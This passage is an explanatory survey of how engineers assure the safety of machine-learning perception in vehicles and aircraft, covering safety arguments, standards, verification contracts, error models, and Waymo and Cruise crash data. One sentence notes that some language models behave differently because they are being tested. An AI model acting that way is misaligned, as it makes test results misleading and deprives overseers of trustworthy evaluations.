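- The result can depend on how someone divides the argument. Two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. If an engineer splits the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent.
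- In a method by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, while confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound. If a subclaim were probably false, reviewers would reject the argument before anyone calculated an average. They consider the splitting example contrived, because evidence for a small part is normally weaker than evidence for the whole. In the hazard example, their method multiplies by confidence in the list, so the result would fall from 89.9 to 0.009 percent.

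These replies answer most of the counterexamples. The splitting problem also disappears if each of the ten parts gets a tenth of the original weight, although someone then has to justify the weights. But the replies don't provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway found missing, since nobody has shown that arguments scored at 99 percent turn out to be wrong less often than those scored at 90 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in one of their own worked examples were "plucked from the air". They value the calculation mainly for comparing arguments and finding which doubts matter most.

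Practitioners seem to share the scepticism. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) reports significant doubt among them that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute figure. Barrett and colleagues still used Bloomfield and Rushby's approach because they expected its comparisons to be useful even if its absolute figures were not.

### Trying to defeat the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to judge an argument by whether it survives determined attempts to refute it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they proposed relating confidence to the number and severity of the possible objections, or defeaters, that engineers have considered and dealt with. An argument is indefeasible when its reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

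Every step of the argument must be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true. If the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing. For example, "The detector passed its tests, so it will work on the route" is missing the claim that the tests represent the route. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Engineers have to refute each one, change the system or the argument, or record it as a residual doubt and show that the risk is negligible.

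This approach is good at exposing a weak subclaim that an average would hide, because one successful objection is enough to stop the argument. It also gives engineers findings they can act on, such as "The log contains no summer data", which is more useful than a confidence of 87 percent. However, reviewers can reject only the objections they think of, and nobody has calibrated their confidence that none remain. Before the Tempe collision, for example, a reviewer might not have asked what happens to an object's tracking history when its label changes.

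Bloomfield and Rushby consider subjective logic a poor fit for their method because, they say, it uses a single calculation to assess an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength. Herd and Heinemann point out that in a purely qualitative argument, a measurement from operation can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Months of good performance then don't directly strengthen the claim, and people have to take them into account in periodic reviews. The two approaches could be combined, with reviewers testing the argument before release and a monitor raising an alarm when later evidence weakens one of its claims.

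Learned components pose a more basic difficulty because Bloomfield and Rushby require a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Under their rules, the safety argument for a driverless bus would probably have to rest on a conventional guard instead of the learned detector. Burton and Herd accept a mix of statistical results and qualitative judgement, which allows more systems to be approved but leaves more doubt about each of them.

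### Standards and regulators

Several standards now require arguments of this kind, at least for road vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires developers to write a safety case for the complete product, including its learned components. Herd and Heinemann, using the 2023 edition, explain that an argument is valid under the standard if evidence supports every claim and objective data support that evidence. Developers must also attach measurements to claims and track those measurements after release. The standard lets developers choose their methods and sets no number of test miles, so they can use a neural network if the safety case for it is acceptable.

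The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, with evidence about its requirements, data, design, testing and operation. While it was still in preparation, Burton and Herd noted that it builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any part being broken, as with the Tempe software.

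ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety in all industries. As a technical report, it offers guidance but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods to reach the same goals, and those for which no known methods are sufficient. A deep network for recognising pedestrians clearly does not belong in the first class. In 2025, ISO and IEC were drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would turn the guidance into requirements.

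Aviation regulators put more weight on the development process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on what it calls learning assurance, which requires developers to control and document the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and components that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal rules for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that also separates components frozen after training from those that continue to learn in service. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods, and following it does not certify a system.

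When *GURU* appeared in 2026, SAE and EUROCAE were still preparing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard that developers could use to show regulators they have met the rules.

Regulators have good reason to accept a careful development process as evidence that conventional flight software is safe, because software developed this way has had very few catastrophic failures over several decades. Learned components have no comparable record. A developer can document every training image and test, and a regulator can confirm that the documents are complete, without either knowing what failure rate such a process usually achieves.

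## Can the requirement be written down?

Every method described so far requires a statement of correct behaviour. A verifier needs a property to prove, a tester needs a rule for which outputs count as failures, a guard needs a set of safe states, and a safety argument needs claims that evidence could support. Engineers can write such a statement for a braking distance or a geofence in a line or two of mathematics, but for perception they often use a phrase such as "detect every pedestrian", which no program can check.

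### What the phrase leaves open

No one has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that engineers use machine learning for vision because they cannot specify the task clearly. Anyone writing a definition has to decide whether it covers a person on a poster, a cyclist who has dismounted, and a child with only one hand visible behind a parked van. Defining "every pedestrian" is no easier, since a person 400 metres away fills a few pixels and makes no difference to what the car should do.

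"Detect" is ambiguous too. Uber's system in Tempe arguably met a requirement to detect Elaine Herzberg, but it failed to predict where she was going.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". This requirement covers sensor signals, a decision to stop, and the action of brakes and tyres. Engineers describe each of these in a different formal language, and a proof in one does not carry over to the next. In *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023), the difficulty is that safety requirements refer to real quantities, such as an aircraft's position, x, while the software that steers the aircraft has only estimates, such as x̂. Somebody has to bound the difference, which for a camera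 means describing how the world produces images.

A requirement for the whole system can be much clearer. Leahy and colleagues mention a target of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. But this doesn't specify what the camera software must do, and checking it directly would mean running an unverified system on public roads for a very long time.

### Why stability is a poor substitute

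Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, meaning that small pixel changes don't change the label. This has the advantage of not requiring a definition of a pedestrian, but for the same reason it doesn't imply accurate perception, since a network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust.

A typical robustness proof also covers the wrong changes for most purposes. The National Academies note that a change in the weather often cannot be described as a set of simple image perturbations. Hu and colleagues show pictures of cars with altered contrast, blur or added noise that people recognise easily but that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, gets wrong. These alterations are far larger than those the proof covers. The National Academies suggest training a generative model to produce realistic changes such as snow, then verifying the network against everything that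 model can produce. Such a proof would cover more relevant images, but it would hold only for snow as the model generates it.

### Starting from the whole system

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued since 2016 that engineers should write the requirement for the whole system, where they know what they want, and derive from it what the learned component has to do. For an emergency brake, they simulate each situation twice, once with a perfect perception stage and once with one that is always wrong. If the car is safe both times or crashes both times, perception makes no difference to the outcome. The network matters only in the remaining situations, so the search for dangerous images can concentrate on them.

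The car in the braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 43.3 metres to stop. Suppose its camera takes ten pictures a second and can first show a person clearly at 49 metres. The car then gets pictures at 49, 47 and 45 metres, and the next one, at 43 metres, comes too late. The derived requirement is therefore that the detector must report the person in at least one of those three pictures. This is weaker than requiring it to detect every pedestrian in every picture, and an engineer can check it on recorded video in which someone has marked the people.

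This method finds failures but cannot show that none exist, an objection that Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, raise against it. They propose contracts instead. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. They split this into two contracts:

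- whenever the classifier reports red, the car stops within three seconds
- whenever the light is red, the classifier reports red.

Together these two imply the requirement. Engineers can prove the first with established tools because it concerns only brakes and conventional software. The second includes everything that is difficult about perception.

To make it provable, Păsăreanu and colleagues group training examples that lie close together and have the same label. Each group defines a region with a centre c and a radius r, and a verifier tries to prove that

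if |x − c| < r, then label(x) = label(c).

They tried the grouping on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, they proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong advisories. The weaker result can be enough if it rules out the dangerous errors. A car that mistakes a green light for yellow loses a little time, while one that mistakes red for green may kill someone.

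When the inputs are camera images, unlike the few physical quantities that ACAS Xu takes, the contracts still rely on the hypothesis that every picture in a region shows the same thing as the picture at its centre. No proof about the network can confirm this hypothesis. The contracts also don't apply to inputs outside the regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues would add a guard that recognises such inputs and makes the system take a safe action.

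### Assumptions that a program can generate

A later study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), leaves the images out of the analysis. It examines an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network named TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

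They divided the distance into three zones (left, centre, right) and the heading into three directions (left, straight, right), which gives nine possible estimates. They first checked that the aircraft would be safe if every estimate were correct. Then they let the estimates take any value and had a program work backwards from the unsafe states to find which estimates could lead there. The remaining estimates defined the weakest assumption, the most permissive condition on perception that still keeps the aircraft safe.

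If the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and pointing further right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and the network may return any of them, including one that wrongly places the aircraft in the centre zone. If the aircraft is in that zone but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine are acceptable, because going straight is also safe. A tester who counted every wrong estimate as a failure would reject networks that could never cause an accident. Boeing was using the derived conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

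The calculation is still practical with finer divisions. With 101 zones instead of three, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, the assumption had only 301, and the program took 82 seconds to run.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the system when a sequence of estimates violates the assumption. The monitor guarantees safety however bad the network is, even though it has no access to the aircraft's true position. It can do this because it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, starting from a known position and using each command to compute where the aircraft must be next. In the version with three zones, the monitor has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model.

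The guarantee therefore depends on the aircraft moving exactly as modelled. A real aircraft drifts with the wind and the slope of the taxiway, which is one reason for giving it a camera. The monitor is also so strict that the calculated probability of it eventually stopping the aircraft approaches 1 on long journeys, though more slowly when the network is more accurate. Stopping may not be safe everywhere. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect a violated requirement but cannot determine what the system should do about it.

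### Modelling the errors instead of the network

A machine-learning component will not fully satisfy its contract. Pinto and colleagues note that a perfect implementation may be unattainable for tasks such as object recognition, and call for contracts that allow for probabilities. An engineer learns little from a contract that holds 98 percent of the time until somebody works out what happens in the other 2 percent.

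One way is to replace the camera and network with a table of how often they make each kind of error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, using 11,108 pictures from Boeing. The table gives the results for heading.

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
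| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the estimates are right for 70 percent of the pictures. The network recognises a left turn almost every time but a right turn about half the time, a dangerous difference that the overall figure doesn't show.

The model combines these probabilities with the controller and the aircraft's movements. α(s, y) is the probability that the network estimates y when the true state is s. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of α(s, y) over all estimates y that make the controller choose an action leading from s to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate the exact probability that this chain ever reaches an unsafe state. The amount of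 computation doesn't increase with the size of the network, because the model represents the network only as a table of the probabilities α(s, y).

The table contains a zero because the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 pictures. The model therefore gives that error a probability of zero, but by the zero-failure rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent. For this reason, Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool that uses the number of pictures behind each entry to calculate a confidence interval for the final result.

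They acknowledge a more serious assumption, that the pictures are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The chain likewise draws a new, unrelated error at every step.

The car that gets three pictures of a pedestrian shows how much this matters. Suppose its detector misses people in 2 percent of frames, and the car fails if it misses three in a row. If misses are independent, the chance for a given run of three frames is

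0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or 8 in a million. But the cause of a miss, such as low sun or a dark coat, usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. If each miss makes a miss in the next frame 90 percent likely, the chance is

0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162,

or 1.6 percent. The detector still misses 2 percent of frames, and the risk is about 2,000 times as high. A requirement that only limits the share of missed frames would accept both detectors. An adequate one has to limit runs of misses, which a developer can measure on video but not on a shuffled collection of still pictures.

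The same doubt applies to a safeguard in the taxiing study. A check on the network accepted 82.1 percent of the pictures, and when it rejects one, the system takes another. If the pictures were independent, three in a row would fail the check about 0.6 percent of the time, but the rate could be far higher when all three show the same wet patch of concrete.

Engineers can model some of this dependence. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright pictures but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. With equal numbers of each, a single pooled model would use the average accuracy, 72.6 percent, and give a 2.1 percent chance of three errors in a row. Separate models for bright and dark give an average chance of 4.9 percent, because errors cluster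 in the dark.

Their method summarises each stretch of operation under one condition by two things, the probability b of failing from each starting state and a matrix A of probabilities for where the system ends up if it doesn't fail. For one stretch followed by another, the probability of failing is

b₁ + A₁b₂,

which is the chance of failing in the first stretch plus the chance of surviving it and failing in the second. They also derive a bound that holds for any order of conditions, so nobody has to know in advance when a cloud will pass. Within each condition, however, the errors are still independent draws. The bound also covers only conditions for which an expert has supplied data.

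*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) argues that scenario-based methods often lack guarantees that account for the limited number of test images.

### Checking whether the error model still applies

Peper and colleagues' method addresses both limited data and changed conditions by using ranges of error probabilities and checking whether they still fit a new environment.

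In Peper and colleagues' artificial navigation task, an agent has to reach a target that it locates with a noisy sensor. The method recognised every large change. The confidence that the model fitted was between 65 and 78 percent in four sets of runs from the original environment, and zero in ten altered environments, where the agent succeeded in between 2.5 and 50.5 percent of runs. The researchers excluded milder changes because they could not tell whether these fell outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles the gradual changes that are common in practice.

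The guarantees were conservative. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each set, but the model checker could guarantee only a 58 percent chance of success. The guarantee depends heavily on how finely engineers divide the space. In one comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed chance of success for the same system from 3.6 to 99.98 percent. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than an unsafe system.

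## Do test results predict behaviour in use?

Failure rates, calibrated probabilities and safety arguments all rest on tests, and they apply to real use only as far as the tests resemble it. The test data may lack a situation that occurs in use, or a simulator may represent it inaccurately. After testing, rare cases may become common, or a new kind of object may appear. Developers may replace the component, so that the test results describe a version no longer in use.

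Reweighting the test results can correct for a change in how often each situation occurs, but not for a situation that nobody tested. Unlike a pedestrian detector, some language models also behave differently because they are being tested.

### Repeating a test on new data

The mildest change to a test is to repeat it with new examples of the same kind. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They collected and labelled new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers they tried were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed.

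Logan Engstrom and colleagues re-examined the experiment in 2020 and traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new pictures were selected. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained. This result is reassuring about the classifiers but rather worrying about accuracy figures, because a detail of picture selection that few people would think to report had changed the result by about eight points.

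Larger changes reduce accuracy more. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a set of tests built around shifts that occur in practice. One test uses small images of lymph-node tissue, some containing tumours. A network trained on images from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2 percent of new images from those hospitals, but only 70.3 percent of images from another hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and pathologists learn to ignore the differences. TaxiNet, the taxiing network, lost even more accuracy between bright and dark pictures.

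The same thing happens with physical tasks. The National Academies give the example of a robot whose success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Tests that varied only the objects would not have revealed this.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals across the United States used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

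In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those stays involved sepsis.

A different mix of patients may explain some of the gap. Wong's group also defined sepsis differently, so some of the gap may come from what each test counted as a correct answer. That explanation does not make the alerts more useful to a doctor who receives them. The company's tests did not cover the question the hospital needed the model to answer, and the hospital could find this out only by testing the model on its own records.

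### Simulation and the real machine

Engineers can simulate as many dangerous situations as they like, but a simulated test can differ from reality in its camera images, its physics, and how other people behave. Engineers encountered this problem with the hardware of the debris-grasping robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes an underwater inspection vehicle whose engineers know only partly how it will move, because of ocean currents and poor sonar data. They check their models against simulation and also use reachability analysis during the mission. This analysis includes the uncertainty about the surroundings, so they do not need an exact model of the sea beforehand.

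*Safety Impact*, a web page where the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its crash data, describes a simulation study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's researchers reconstructed the crashes and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

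The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because many fatal crashes start with someone who is drunk, speeding or distracted, and a car that keeps to the speed limit avoids those almost automatically. The second figure comes from a harder test, but it depends on how the simulator models what the software would have perceived and how the other driver would have moved. A reconstruction of human crashes also cannot include the crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

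Engineers can check a simulator by having it predict frequent events, such as hard braking or being hit from behind at low speed, and comparing the predictions with what happens on the road. A simulator must pass this check to be credible for fatal crashes, but it may still be wrong about them because they involve higher speeds and more unusual behaviour.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's fleet is now the largest field test of a learned perception system in public traffic. The most useful independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways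 because Waymo did not carry passengers or drive empty on them during that period.

Companies had to report even slight contact to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported to the police. To make the crashes comparable, Teoh and colleagues read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors. They counted "maybe" as yes. The expected numbers in the table are based on human drivers' crash rates and Waymo's mileage.

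| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Car drives into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Vehicle behind drives into the car | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
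| Car and pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Car and cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The results for pedestrians and cyclists, and for some individual cities, are based on too little data to support any conclusion. Waymo's rate was 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

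The obvious weak point is the judgement about which crashes to count. Teoh and colleagues dismissed 308 of the 372 crashes that Waymo reported in driverless operation. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of those dismissals were wrong, which seems very unlikely. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

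The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's figure includes an estimate for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Without the estimate for unreported injuries, it would still be about 4.6. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together with other differences in method they change the benchmark fivefold. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is lower than either human figure.

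The human average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age and safety features of the cars explain little of the difference. No similar comparison exists for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

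Empty cars complicate the injury figures. Nobody was on board in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes that passed a severity test and found that people were injured in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. But occupancy cannot explain why the driverless cars crash less often. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

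Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data and so can include other companies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. The language model used to classify the crash reports matched the official crash type only 74 percent of the time, but Jang checked that its errors could not easily explain the result for single-vehicle crashes. Under the broader of two definitions of driverless operation, 79 percent of the crashes involved Waymo cars, so the findings still mainly concern one company.

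*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, had reported a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles. The company has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95 percent reduction implies about three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The company also counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. These later figures are large enough to be statistically convincing, but they use Waymo's benchmark, and no independent group has yet repeated the analysis over the full distance.

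### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. The human drivers in their sample were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which implies about 1.1 for Waymo's distance. (This rate is higher than the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) A fleet exactly as dangerous as the human one would have had no fatal crash with probability

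e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33.

A clean record that an average fleet would achieve one time in three is almost no evidence.

By June 2026 the expected number of deaths at the same rate had grown to about six. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not report them separately because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. This may be too cautious. If six is the right expectation, only a count of zero or one would be significantly lower. The right expectation for Waymo's streets may differ from six, but the count would now be worth publishing next to its benchmark.

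### Failures that the tests had not anticipated

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car was designed to move out of traffic after a collision of that kind.

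The designers had specified what the car should do after a collision without providing for a person underneath it, so neither harder braking nor a lower average error rate in the pedestrian detector would have prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that such a collision with a risk of serious injury would have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a developer would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to exclude a rate in that range, whereas Cruise's cars had covered roughly five million miles without a driver.

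California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Yet Cruise's crashes do not stand out much in Teoh and colleagues' data. They judged that the car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes and 16 percent of Waymo's. They could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they did not have its mileage.

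The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, but every car in a fleet runs the same software and can make the same mistake in the same place. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger than these intervals indicate. In December 2023, for example, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The software had misjudged how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software of 444 cars.

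A later recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 cars and concerned low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Another, in December 2025, covered about 3,000 cars and concerned school buses. In Austin, the school district had recorded about 20 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed a bus that had stopped for children, some of them after the company had updated the software to prevent this. These cases don't affect a crash rate because none was a crash, but a car could have killed a child crossing in front of the bus. Teoh and colleagues mention that the NTSB also opened an investigation in 2026, after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

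Recalls are a poor measure of how dangerous a fleet of driverless cars is, because a recall usually means a software update, and a company that looks hard for problems may issue more recalls. They are better evidence of what testing misses. Thorough testing before release still left failures involving tow trucks, gates and school buses, all of which are common in American cities.

New kinds of object are a problem even in the data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found ten reported collisions between driverless cars and electric scooters or similar devices, but had to leave such crashes out when comparing crashes by type because the police data do not identify those devices.

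### Continuing validation after release

Many safety engineers reply that nobody should expect tests before release to find every problem, and that validation has to continue for as long as the system operates. Under UL 4600, developers must track measurements called safety performance indicators after release. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it is evidence that the safety claim it tracks is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

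The campus shuttle bus's safety case claims that it misses at most one pedestrian encounter in 1,000. Over 5,000 encounters, a bus that only just meets the claim would miss five on average, and it would miss eleven or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. Eleven misses would therefore be a reasonable threshold for raising an alarm. But a bus that misses encounters at twice the claimed rate would reach that threshold only about 42 percent of the time, so the university would probably need more data to notice the problem. Checking the count every day would cause more false alarms unless the threshold were raised.

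The bus cannot count the pedestrians it never detected, but engineers can identify those it detected late. If the bus first detected someone at 20 metres, engineers can check earlier images to see whether the person was already visible at 49 metres. Late detections are far more common than collisions, so an indicator based on them gives an earlier warning. Engineers still have to assume that the indicator predicts collisions, and only data on actual collisions can confirm this.

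Bloomfield and Rushby accept this kind of learning where some failures are tolerable, especially for new technology, but not as the main strategy where a failure would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society. Even there, they think detecting near misses could provide early warning. Driverless cars fall between these two cases, because society tolerates traffic deaths in general but not necessarily a death that a company's safety case was supposed to rule out.

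Outside researchers and regulators depend on incident reports. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, explains that since June 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, including cars with advanced driver assistance. The agency can use these reports to look for defects, but it is hard to calculate how safe a fleet is because companies do not have to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present system would not allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

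The crash reports are also difficult to use. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and more than one company may report the same crash. Operators also record driverless operation differently. Waymo gives the driver type as "none", while Cruise put "remote". Jang shows that counting only "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another operator. Towing is an unreliable sign of severity, because a company may have a slightly damaged car towed if it can no longer drive itself. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

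Because the companies write the descriptions, the text can also leave out facts or favour the car. In Jang's data, 46 percent of the crashes for which the structured form named a police agency would have counted as too minor to report, because the written description didn't mention the police. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model used to classify the descriptions identified this in only 7. Human readers may do better, but the same omissions and bias could mislead them too.

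NHTSA has since raised the damage threshold, which will remove many reports of trivial crashes. Teoh and colleagues also ask for one clearly marked record per crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and compulsory reporting of monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

### Evidence from an earlier version

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines all its software releases, so it does not describe a single system. The company says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few in each for firm statistics. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown quickly.

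Pooling crash data across software releases can hide a drop in safety. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new release then doubles that rate over the next 20 million miles. The pooled rate rises only to 0.72, which looks negligible. The new release's own data give a clear warning, with about 27 injury crashes where the old release would have had about 13.

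The argument about too few miles was stronger when the fleet was small. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove more than 90 million in the following six months. At its average injury crash rate, it would have about 60 injury crashes in those six months, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25 percent. It would have only about one crash involving death or serious injury, so pooling data is still necessary for those crashes.

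Before a release, engineers can preserve some of the old evidence by comparing the two versions directly. Let p_old and p_new be their failure rates on the same kind of input, and let d be the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. If the new version fails on an input, either the old version gave the same wrong output or the two outputs differ. Therefore

p_new ≤ p_old + d.

Engineers can measure d without knowing the right answers, so they can use millions of unlabelled pictures. If the versions differ on 1 percent of 30,000 pictures, people have to examine only those 300, which cuts the labelling work to about a hundredth. If the new version is right wherever the old one was, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it introduces failures on at most 1 in 10,000 pictures.

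This works for a component that labels pictures, but much less well for one that drives. Once the new version brakes where the old one did not, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened, so engineers have to simulate what happens next. The pictures must also represent future use, because engineers cannot test how either version responds to this year's new vehicles using pictures of last year's roads.

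### Whether the tests predicted the record

A good safety record in use does not prove that the tests before release were good predictors. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and describes the crash data as a later check on that process. To test the process, the company would have to publish a forecast for each release, such as the expected rate of injury crashes by type and city, along with the mileage and crashes that followed. Several accurate forecasts, including some for newly opened cities, would support the methods much better than a low crash rate alone. A badly wrong forecast could help identify which part of the testing to distrust.

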